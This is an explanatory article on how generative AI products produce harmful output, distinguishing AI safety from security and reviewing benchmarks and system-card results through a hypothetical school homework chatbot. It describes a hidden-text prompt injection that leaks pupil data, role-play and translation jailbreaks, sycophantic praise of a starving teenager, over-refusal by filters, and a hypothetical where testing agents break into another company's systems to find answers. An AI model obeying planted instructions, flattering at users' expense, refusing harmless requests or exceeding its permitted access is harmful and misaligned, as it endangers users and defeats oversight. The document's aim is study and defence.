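# Preventing Generative AI Products from Producing Harmful Content, and How Ethical Review Fits with Security Testing

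## How an AI product can cause harm when nobody attacks it

Generative AI products write text, draw pictures or speak in response to people's requests. ChatGPT is the best known, and many smaller tutoring, shopping and companion apps run on similar technology. Such a product can hurt people even when nobody attacks it and it works just as its makers built it. Defences against attackers do little to prevent this harm.

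Imagine a homework chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17, which a small company sells to schools. Pupils type in questions or upload worksheets, and the bot explains, corrects and encourages. It stores each pupil's name, school and recent chats, and it can open web pages.

A boy gives a chatbot a physics worksheet from a free revision site. Whoever made the worksheet added an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI system to open a certain web address and attach the pupil's name, school and recent messages. The chatbot processes the instruction along with the physics and sends the data to a stranger, while the boy sees only an explanation of Newton's second law.

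Late one evening, a fifteen-year-old girl stops working on an essay and tells a chatbot that she has barely eaten for three days, feels disgusting and keeps getting dizzy in class. She asks what she should do. The chatbot suggests ways to get through lessons on an empty stomach and compliments her on her willpower.

The worksheet attack was a prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives the company's instructions, the boy's question and the worksheet as a single text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a language model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. His example is a job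 applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

Pupils can attack the bot too. A boy who wants bomb-making instructions might ask it to play a film villain who explains every step. This is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

Nobody attacked the bot on Thursday, and the girl was an ordinary user who wasn't trying to break it or cause harm. Even the strongest possible defence against hidden instructions would not have changed the reply. She received harmful output, which is a product's text, images, audio or advice when it injures, degrades, deceives or endangers people, whether or not anyone meant it to. Preventing the bot's own reply from hurting her is a matter of output safety, while keeping the worksheet's author away from the boy's data is a matter of security.

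Specialists disagree about where AI security ends and AI safety begins. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes securing AI as defence against malicious actors and AI safety as the reduction of harm from misuse or malfunction, so misuse could fall under either. Some rule-makers already treat the two separately. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for schools in England updated in January 2026, places jailbreaking under security and has separate headings for filtering, mental health and manipulation. Under mental health, the department expects a product to detect signs of distress, such as spikes in night-time use, and always direct the learner to human help. The homework bot could meet every security expectation and still fail to detect the girl's distress or direct her to human help.

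### How developers assemble the product

The company behind the homework bot rents a model from a large AI developer and adds its own parts. The model is the trained network that turns input into output. The generative AI product that the company offers to users is that model together with its instructions, filters, interface and connected tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system built around several models. Any part of a product can cause harmful output, even without an attacker.

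The bottom layer is pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter out some of the harmful and duplicate material, and spend weeks or months training a network to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* gives the example of the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)" because the question looks like a line from an exam. The web is also full of racist and sexist writing and common errors, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, and a base model can reproduce them. If its training text included forums where people trade fasting tips, a message like the girl's can lead it to produce more such tips.

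The developer next fine-tunes the base model on instructions paired with good responses, written by people or more advanced models. This teaches the model to answer the question about France, but also to repeat the writers' habitual mistakes. If the tutors who wrote the chemistry examples never mentioned opening a window, the bot may leave it out too, and a pupil trying the experiment in a bedroom could breathe the fumes. CSET points out that the standard methods at this stage also give developers no way to train a model away from especially bad answers, since they provide only examples to copy.

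Reinforcement learning from ratings partly fills that gap. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then adjust the main model towards answers that score well. The raters are the weak point, because they can mistake a bad answer for a good one and people tend to like being agreed with. If approval from pupils feeds into the ratings, the bot may drift into sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. The compliment on the girl's willpower is an example. In mathematics, developers can avoid relying on raters by rewarding answers that are verifiably correct, but a reply to an unhappy fifteen-year-old can't be checked that way.

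At this point the homework company takes over from the model's developer and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt might tell the model to be a friendly study coach, keep pupils motivated, and never end a chat without an answer. These instructions are sensible for algebra, but the last one conflicts with what the bot should do for the girl, which is to send her to a person who can help. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a chain of command under which its models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers such as the homework company, and from users. The Model Spec itself, the document that governs how these models should behave, acknowledges that the assistant might cause harm simply by following user or developer instructions (OpenAI, 2025).

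The model is surrounded by filters. Most are classifiers, separate models that label an input or an output as allowed or disallowed. The homework bot might run one on each pupil's message and another on each reply. A classifier can only apply the categories that its makers wrote down. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani, Chi and colleagues, 2023) sets this rule for one such filter: when a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources is inappropriate, however supportive. The girl says that she is dizzy but never states such an intent, so the filter must infer it.

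Other cases fall outside the categories. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The chatbot helps with the homework, and a filter that looks for forbidden content finds none because the danger is in the child's life, not in the reply. Warning signs may also be spread across a long conversation in which no single message stands out, which is why OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns risk that emerges over time.

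Filters can also block too much. For example, a history pupil asks how Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews, and the homework bot blocks the question as hate speech. This is over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It is more serious when a pupil finally mentions being hit at home and the filter blanks out the message because it contains violence.

The last layer is the bot's tools for web search, file access and email. On Monday a tool sent the boy's data out of the product, but tools can also do damage without an attacker. The bot may look up the safe dose of a painkiller, find an outdated page and repeat its figure. Or the company may add a weekly summary to help parents, and the boyfriend may open the one sent to the home of the child with the sore arm. Egal and Taskin warn that alerting the parents is not neutral if one of them may be hurting the child.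 The Department for Education has such alerts go to the school's safeguarding lead.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harmful output, such as training, a line in the system prompt, a filter, an age limit or a human check. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and credits it with stronger protection against misuse. That protection depends on the safeguards failing in different ways. The homework bot's safeguards could all fail in the same way on Thursday, because its fine-tuning, system prompt and filters all assume that the pupil is asking about schoolwork.

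### What kinds of output do harm

Developers and test-makers sort harmful output into categories, and their lists overlap heavily. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazard categories for general-purpose chatbots. In several of them, a reply may describe or explain a dangerous act but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

The harmful content the girl met was encouragement of self-harm. The definition covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, but leaves out risky things that people do for other reasons, such as smoking or extreme sports. The category of help with violence has exclusions too. The homework bot can explain how a medieval siege worked or write a scene in which one bank robber eggs on another, but it must not draw up a plan for a bullied pupil who wants to hurt a classmate. That pupil intends harm, so he is not an ordinary user, but he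 asks directly and doesn't try to trick the bot.

Sexual content needs more detailed rules. Material that sexualises children is unacceptable in any product, and even a description of the abuse is a violation, although factual information about the subject is not. Sharing intimate pictures of people without their consent is also a violation, and a product that generates such pictures can cause the same harm. Ghosh and colleagues class erotic chat between adults as a contextual hazard, meaning that it is a wanted feature in some products but unacceptable in one for children, such as the homework bot.

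Hateful output demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race or religion. Stereotyping is less obvious. If every engineer in the bot's maths problems is a man and every nurse is a woman, no single problem would offend anyone, but the harm comes from the pattern a pupil sees over a year.

Dangerous advice includes the bedroom experiment and the painkiller dose, along with legal and financial guidance that a reader might act on. *AILuminate* accepts specialised advice if it carries a disclaimer, and its graders do not check whether the advice is true. This is practical for a test that must grade thousands of answers, but a wrong dose followed by "consult a doctor" would pass, and a tired teenager may not read as far as the disclaimer. Models can also make false statements about people because they tend to fill gaps with something plausible. For example, a pupil writing about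 local politics might ask about a councillor, and the bot might invent a fraud conviction, which would damage the councillor's reputation even though nobody intended a libel.

None of the twelve categories specifically covers flattery that feeds delusion. For example, a pupil might become convinced that the page numbers in his textbook contain messages meant for him. The bot, trained to give answers people like, congratulates him on noticing and suggests more pages to check. Each reply is polite and contains no forbidden words. The Department for Education covers a milder form of flattery under manipulation. It tells suppliers that products should not flatter, and gives "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" as an example. Lists written with teenagers in mind add other subjects. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* includes romantic roleplay, body image and requests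 to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among those that need extra care.

### How a company can look for these harms before release

A company that wants to find such failures early can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule. The benchmark's makers define what counts as a violation, write the prompts, send them to the product, and have people or a classifier label the answers. Because every product gets the same prompts, a school could compare the homework bot with a rival, but it would not learn how either one responds to questions the makers did not think of.

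Red teaming is open-ended testing by people or programs who try to make a product fail. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that it takes far more human effort than a benchmark but can uncover new kinds of harm. Their team at Microsoft plays both attackers and ordinary users, whom they call benign. For the homework bot, one tester would plant hidden lines in worksheets. Another would play the girl for an evening, starting with the essay and gradually revealing her hunger.

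Neither method is enough to decide whether the bot is fit to sell. The company also needs an impact assessment, which is a written account, made before release, of who the product may affect, how it may harm them and what the company will do about it. An honest assessment of the homework bot would state that teenagers will use it alone at night and will talk to it about more than homework. The company then holds a release review to decide, based on the assessment and the test results, whether the product may ship. The reviewers might approve the fix for the worksheet but still delay the launch until the bot responds to the girl by directing her to someone who can help.

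## Where the line between security and harmful output is drawn

The company behind the homework bot will probably send the doctored worksheet to its security staff. The reply to the hungry girl might go to a safety team, an ethics reviewer or nobody, depending on how the company divides the work. Researchers have mainly proposed dividing it either by what needs protection or by whether somebody intends harm.

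### Two ways to sort the problems

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as protecting the outside world from a system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The girl belongs to the outside world, so the bot's reply to her is a safety problem. The worksheet's author took control of the bot from outside, so keeping him out is a security problem. Older industries make a similar distinction. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and flight procedures, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors.

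Security specialists usually divide system security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the homework bot, confidentiality means that strangers can't read pupils' chats, integrity means that nobody can change the bot's behaviour without permission, and availability means that the bot works when pupils need it. The worksheet's author broke confidentiality and integrity, but the girl's conversation broke none of the three.

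Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws the same line and warns against using security methods to look for safety problems. Threat modelling, for example, means working out who might attack a system and how. A company that did this for the homework bot could find the worksheet attack, but the girl isn't attacking anything, so she would never appear in the analysis.

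Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that can "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. A secure system, by their definition, stays "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

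A security problem in this sense needs an asset, an adversary who intends to steal, damage or misuse it, and a vulnerability that lets them do so. The asset can be anything of value, such as the model, its data or a task it performs. In the worksheet attack, the asset is the boy's data, the adversary is the worksheet's author, and the vulnerability is the model's failure to separate instructions from data. The girl's conversation has no adversary, so it is a safety problem.

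Lin and colleagues explain why the two need different tools with an example from computer networks. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of a message. Alice sends Bob a message with its checksum, and Bob recalculates the number. If noise on the line has changed a letter, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But Eve can easily change the message on purpose without Bob noticing, by calculating a new checksum and sending it with the altered message. To stop her, Alice uses a message authentication code. Calculating this code takes a secret key that only Alice and Bob have, so Eve can't produce the right code for her altered message.

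The homework bot's self-harm filter is like the checksum. It may catch most of what distressed pupils write, because they aren't trying to hide anything. But a pupil who wants to get a message past the filter can keep rewording it until it gets through.

Even a single rule can serve both purposes. Suppose the company forbids the bot to send a pupil's records outside the school. The rule is a security measure against the worksheet's author, but it is a safety measure if the company worries that the bot might email the wrong parent by mistake. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, makes the same point: the label depends on the source of the risk, not on how the rule reads. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools.)

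### Why accidents and attacks need different measurements

Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million, and people hold 100 million conversations with a product every day. The fault then causes about 100 accidents a day, but an attacker who knows which words trigger it can cause it every time. Qi and colleagues use the same one-in-a-million figure to explain why the risk of accidents should be assessed by the average failure rate, and the risk of attacks by the worst case.

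Let L(x) be the harm that follows when a user sends the input x, with L equal to 1 for inputs that trigger the fault and 0 for all others. To reduce accidents, a developer lowers the average of L over the inputs that ordinary users send, which here is 0.000001. To stop attacks, the developer must lower the maximum of L over every input that an attacker could send, which here is 1. A fix that makes the fault half as common among ordinary users halves the average and cuts daily accidents from 100 to 50, but the maximum stays at 1 because an attacker can still trigger the fault.

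Faults in ordinary use and deliberate attacks also need different tests. A company that samples 10,000 ordinary conversations has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. It would need about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling makes little sense for attacks, because an attacker searches for the weak spot. Testers have to search too, and a single attack that works can be enough to discredit a defence. If they find none, a more patient attacker may still succeed.

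Rare failures matter more as more people use a product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A failure that reached one in a million of those users each week would harm about 700 people.

An average failure rate can also hide the fact that a system fails everyone in a particular group. Engineers can estimate how often a physical component will break by counting random failures, but Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the failure whenever the right conditions arise. Language models add some randomness, since the same question can get different answers, but the flaw is still in the design. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 comes from a pupil who has stopped eating, and that the homework bot mishandles all of these chats but no others. The company could truthfully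 report that 99.99 per cent of chats went well. If an eating disorder clinic then bought the bot for its school, the failure rate would rise sharply without any change to the software.

Khlaaf's remedy comes from self-driving cars, whose makers write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. The homework company could likewise state which ages, subjects and times of day its bot is for, and measure failures separately in each. Khlaaf also multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity, so a rare reply that could put a child in hospital can rank above a common arithmetic mistake. However, Khlaaf calls estimating these probabilities for AI systems an open problem.

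Qi and colleagues think it is a mistake to dismiss a safeguard because attackers can get round it. Filters such as Llama Guard and training on human ratings fail against determined attackers, but they reduce accidental harm. Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-made, are similar. Somebody who wants to pass off an AI-written essay can rewrite it until the mark disappears, but a teacher could still spot the essays of pupils who left the text unchanged.

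Improving a model's performance in the worst case can make its average performance worse. For example, adversarial training, or training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. If a company judged the homework bot only by how well it withstood jailbreaks, the bot might become harder to trick but worse at chemistry. Qi and colleagues found signs of the opposite problem, neglect of security, in the documents that developers publish about their models. One technical report on Meta's Llama models contained the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on AI.

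### Cases that are hard to sort

If a boy gets the bot to explain bomb-making by asking it to play a film villain, Lin and colleagues consider the jailbreak a security failure because he deliberately got round the bot's safeguards. Qi and colleagues see two failures. Breaking the safeguard is a security failure because the safeguard is part of the system, but if somebody then builds the bomb, any injuries it causes are a safety failure.

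This separation helps in the debate over whether jailbreaks matter. Qi and colleagues argue that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if, as critics say, the bomb-making answers from jailbroken models are too naive to be of practical use. They add that studying such failures now prepares developers for models that can do more damage. The critics' point has weakened since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

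Intent is also hard to infer from a conversation. Someone who wants to build a bomb and someone writing a screenplay could type the same words and get the same answer. A company that classifies failures by intent would call the first a security failure and the second a safety failure, but it has only the text in its logs to tell them apart. Classifying failures by what needs protection at least lets the company record that the safeguard failed and the product gave dangerous instructions.

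An attacker and an ordinary user can run into the same weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other common languages, although models understand many more. An attacker can exploit this gap by translating a harmful request. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which translating requests into less common languages raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. A pupil who speaks one of those languages at home could run into the same weakness just by asking for help. Villa and colleagues would call the translated attack a security problem and the pupil's conversation a safety problem, but better training in that language could help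 with both.

A plain request is harder to classify. The bullied pupil who wants to hurt a classmate asks the homework bot for a plan, without any role-play or hidden text, and the bot writes one. Under Qi and colleagues' approach this is a safety failure, because the product helped to harm somebody outside it and nobody broke its safeguards. It doesn't fit clearly under either of Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the pupil intends the harm, so it is hardly an accident, but he has not attacked the bot's data, algorithms or operations. Their examples for chatbots could support either label, since they put avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security.

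*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), from Google DeepMind, has more useful terms for this case. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm, and malicious abuse means exploiting the AI system itself. The bullied pupil is guilty of malicious use but not malicious abuse, while a jailbreaker can be guilty of both. Other classifications differ on where they place misuse. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, puts it under security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terms, lists misuse as a source of security risk and foreseeable misuse as a source of safety risk.

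Where a company draws this line can affect what it tests. If it gives all misuse to security staff, they may spend their time on clever tricks and never simply ask the model for harmful content. Qi and colleagues describe the opposite problem in early red teaming of language models, which seldom included attacks that security researchers already knew about.

Tay is an older case that people can describe as an attack, a design fault, or both. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and soon withdrew it because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Those who call it an attack can say that some users deliberately fed Tay offensive material and got it to respond in kind. Those who call it a design fault can say that Microsoft let the bot pick up material from strangers on a public platform without adequate protection against what they might say.

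Qi and colleagues mention Tay as a grey area because people sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, Microsoft would have to separate the users who meant to sabotage Tay from those who were joking, even though both contributed to the same offensive messages. Under Qi and colleagues' approach, the users' manipulation of Tay is a security problem and the abuse that other people read is a safety problem, whatever the users' motives. That approach doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to Microsoft. Microsoft's red team now records the person involved and the resulting harm separately, so it doesn't have to put such cases in a single category.

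A company can also cause harm on purpose. For example, a shopping assistant's system prompt might tell it to steer customers towards expensive loans they don't need. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and it is doing what its owner wants. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety is limited to unintended harm, so it doesn't obviously cover this case. Khlaaf's definition covers it because she includes harm from a system's purpose as well as from its failures. For the same reason, she objects to treating safety as making AI do what people intend.

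The product could also carry out an attack itself. For example, a developer might test how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents might leave the test environment and break into another company's systems to look for the test answers.

When a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems, that company has a security failure, because an outsider has got in. The developer has a safety failure, because its product has harmed somebody else. Qi and colleagues' approach supports both classifications, as long as one specifies whose system needs protecting. Classifying the case by intent is much harder, because the developer didn't mean its agents to attack anyone, but the agents break in deliberately to get the answers. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders as adversaries, and an AI agent does not fit easily into any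 of these categories.

Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors, and they explicitly exclude the model itself from those actors. Under that definition, the developer's side of the break-in would be a safety problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, instead includes the containment of potentially malicious agents in AI security. This is practical because security engineers can restrict an agent with the access limits and isolation they have long used against human intruders. Those controls would not have prevented the homework bot's unkind answer to the girl.

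### Wider meanings of both words

Many people use either "safety" or "security" to cover nearly everything. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that Lin and colleagues quote, counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The report defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The 2026 edition still covers malicious use alongside malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

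This broad meaning is fairly new. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of how criminals and states might exploit AI, described the existing safety literature as focused on unintended harm and treated deliberate misuse as a separate subject. The broad meaning suits an international report because governments want to know about serious harm whether or not it is intentional. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to count accidents or search for attacks.

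Some security writers do the reverse and treat safety as part of security. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define safety and security separately but call their combined scheme the "AI Security Framework". It lists 25 categories of harmful content alongside 19 possible attacker goals. They argue that attackers often combine the two, for example by getting past a content filter while stealing data. That is a good reason for security staff to know about harmful content. The girl's conversation could still get too little attention in a scheme that gives so much space to attackers' goals and methods.

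Other critics think that both sides focus too much on technology. Qi and colleagues cite Raji and Dobbe (2023), who argue for a sociotechnical view of AI safety, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as the software. Dobbe develops the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, where he argues that designers can build safety only into whole systems, never into a model alone. For example, the homework bot's advice to speak to the school counsellor does little for the girl if the school has no counsellor or nobody reads messages until Monday, and a test of the bot's reply would miss this problem.

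Dobbe also objects to calling the results of a foreseeable malfunction "unintended harms". This objection is a serious problem for definitions based on intent. The homework company could easily foresee that some pupils would bring up more than homework. The company doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but calling the bot's reply an accident suggests that nobody could have prevented it.

Calling a problem a security threat or a safety harm can also affect how quickly anyone responds. Zhang and colleagues observe that security threats more often lead to technical fixes, whereas safety harms depend more on platform policies, cooperation between institutions and new laws, all of which take longer. The homework company might block the hidden worksheet instruction within days, but it could take months to agree with schools on who should answer an alert at midnight.

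Translation complicates the distinction further because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues recall that this ambiguity mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries. It could often share safety methods, but sharing information about security might have exposed weaknesses in its own defences. Talks on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if one government takes the phrase to include protection against attackers and another does not.

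A broad label can also lead people to miss part of the work it covers. The US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but they overlooked cybersecurity, so the agency issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered it. A law followed in 2022.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, prompting concern that safety would receive less attention. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* described the change as part of a move by Britain and the United States to treat AI safety mainly as a security issue. A narrower remit might leave out ethical concerns such as bias in AI decisions. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises searches for security flaws, said some work on harmful output appeared to be continuing, including efforts to prevent AI from generating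 child sexual abuse material. It was not yet clear which other projects would lose priority.

Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that it was a mistake to separate bias from other harmful content too casually. He also worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as they had in arguments about social media.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat includes the renamed institute, did drop bias, which the 2025 edition had covered along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects. But the report gives a different reason. It says it now concentrates on risks from the most capable AI and is meant to complement other work on the broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

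## Tests with fixed sets of prompts

A benchmark is the cheapest way for the homework company to find out how often its bot would give a reply like the one the girl received. The result depends heavily on who wrote the prompts, how many there are and who decides which answers are bad.

### How a benchmark is made

In 2020 most language models simply continued text, so researchers tested them with the beginnings of sentences. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) assembled 100,000 of these prompts to measure how readily pretrained models produce abusive text. It became well known for showing that a model could produce toxic text even after an innocuous opening. The paper also examined two large collections of web text, including the one used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, to find out where the toxicity came from.

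*GLaM* (2021) applies the test to a later Google model, using Perspective to score both the prompts and the model's continuations. Perspective is a program that estimates the probability that people would find a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive them out of a conversation. The more toxic the prompt, the more toxic the continuation tended to be, but even a mild prompt was very likely to produce at least one continuation that most people would call toxic.

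That result depends on repeated sampling, which means giving the model the same prompt many times because its answers vary. If each continuation has a 1 per cent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 22 per cent in 25 attempts and 63 per cent in 100. The GLaM team thought that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

A benchmark for a chatbot follows similar steps. Suppose the homework company wants to test how its bot handles disordered eating. It first defines a violation, such as giving a calorie target below a safe level or explaining how to hide skipped meals. It then writes 200 prompts that might lead to a violation and sends each one ten times. A person or another model labels the 2,000 answers. If 40 are violations, the rate is 2 per cent. The company should also check which prompts produced them, because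 four prompts that lead to a violation every time need a different fix from 40 prompts that each do so once. The test also needs some harmless questions about nutrition, since a bot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

No single score shows how much models have improved since 2020. The old test measured how a model finished a sentence someone else had started, while current tests mostly measure how a chatbot answers a request. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built a harder set of prompts because its models were already doing so well on the standard one. A safer model can therefore score lower on a newer test than a less safe model did on an older one.

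### AILuminate

The AILuminate benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds tests for AI. Its safety test has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. Half are public so developers can practise on them, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test. If all the prompts were public, a developer could train a model to handle them without making it safer on other prompts.

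Ghosh and colleagues divide the twelve hazard categories into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards (psychological, social or economic damage) and contextual hazards, which depend on the situation. They designed the prompts to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour, so a product's violation rate doesn't show how often an ordinary pupil would receive a harmful answer.

Each test consists of one prompt and one answer. MLCommons leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations or over repeated use, and gives bias as an example. The homework bot could pass every test and still make every engineer in its maths problems a man. The benchmark would also miss a bot that answers the girl's first message well but starts praising her willpower an hour later.

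MLCommons grades each product by comparing it with a reference built from accessible current models. Suppose the reference gives 240 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. A product with fewer than 120 violations is "Very Good", one with 120 to 360 is "Good", one with more than 360 is "Fair", and one with more than 720 is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which requires fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers to be violations, or fewer than 12 in this example. A "Very Good" product could therefore give more than a hundred violating answers. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, not that the product is free of risk.

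Several leading models have received grades of "Good" or "Very Good", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. In MLCommons' French-language results, two small models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, are both graded "Good". MLCommons tested these two without outside filters, so a product built on either could do better or worse. The French results also omit models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, because providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their scores. A school that relied on the published grades could not compare those models with the others.

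A separate test covers deliberate attacks, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* classifies it as a security test. It uses the same hazard categories but adds jailbreaks, and measures how much worse a model does under attack than on the plain prompts. Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse under attack. The jailbreak test is still a draft, and MLCommons withholds the models' names, so a school can't use it to choose a product.

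### What developers report about their own models

When large developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of both single messages and whole conversations. Anthropic ran the single-message tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. It tested the model alone, as other companies receive it through the API (the service for building Claude into their own products), and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its own chatbot for adults. It left out the extra filters it normally runs alongside the model.

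Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67 per cent of the harmful requests. The claude.ai system prompt raised this to 99.53 per cent. Many of the failures concerned illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to give the dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely.

To test conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described imaginary users, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played these users. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

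| Subject | Single message, API | Single message, claude.ai | Conversation, API | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% | experts' review only | experts' review only |

The self-harm figure of 99.30 per cent counts single replies, while the 60 per cent figure counts whole conversations, which give the model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 99.3 per cent chance of being acceptable, ten replies in a row would all be acceptable 93 per cent of the time, and a conversation would need about 73 replies for the figure to fall to 60 per cent. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The simulated users also gradually push the model towards a bad answer, and the graders penalise subtler faults, such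 as agreeing with a user that self-harm brings relief. Anthropic notes that the replies containing such remarks discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but it still considers the remarks undesirable.

The margin of 14 points is so wide that Fable 5.1's 60 per cent is not clearly better than the 54 per cent of Mythos 5, an earlier model. If the margin is a standard 95 per cent interval, it is about what one would expect from 50 independent conversations. Anthropic also uses a different marking scheme for each subject, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5.1 handles child safety better than self-harm.

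The homework company should pay most attention to the difference between the API and claude.ai. If it rented this model, it would get the API version and have to write its own system prompt. A prompt telling the bot to be friendly and never end a chat without an answer would not provide the protection that Anthropic's instructions gave. Anthropic encourages API customers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, and has additional requirements for those that serve minors.

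OpenAI takes many of its test prompts from real use. It tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult conversations, including ones that its existing models had handled badly, and stresses that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these safety tests. In its August update on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gives Sol a score of 0.934 on self-harm and 0.922 on sexual content involving minors, so about 7 and 8 per cent of the answers, respectively, broke its rules.

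These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the companies chose different prompts and wrote different rules, and OpenAI deliberately looked for cases that were hard for its models. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across its own cards, because it changes its prompts, policies and graders over time. Only scores within one table come from the same test, so GPT-5.5's self-harm score of 0.959 on an earlier card doesn't show that it is safer than Sol.

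Small sets of prompts make some differences look larger than they are. The extremism scores in the August table are 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which would match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. If the set has only 53 prompts, one bad answer lowers a model's score by almost two percentage points.

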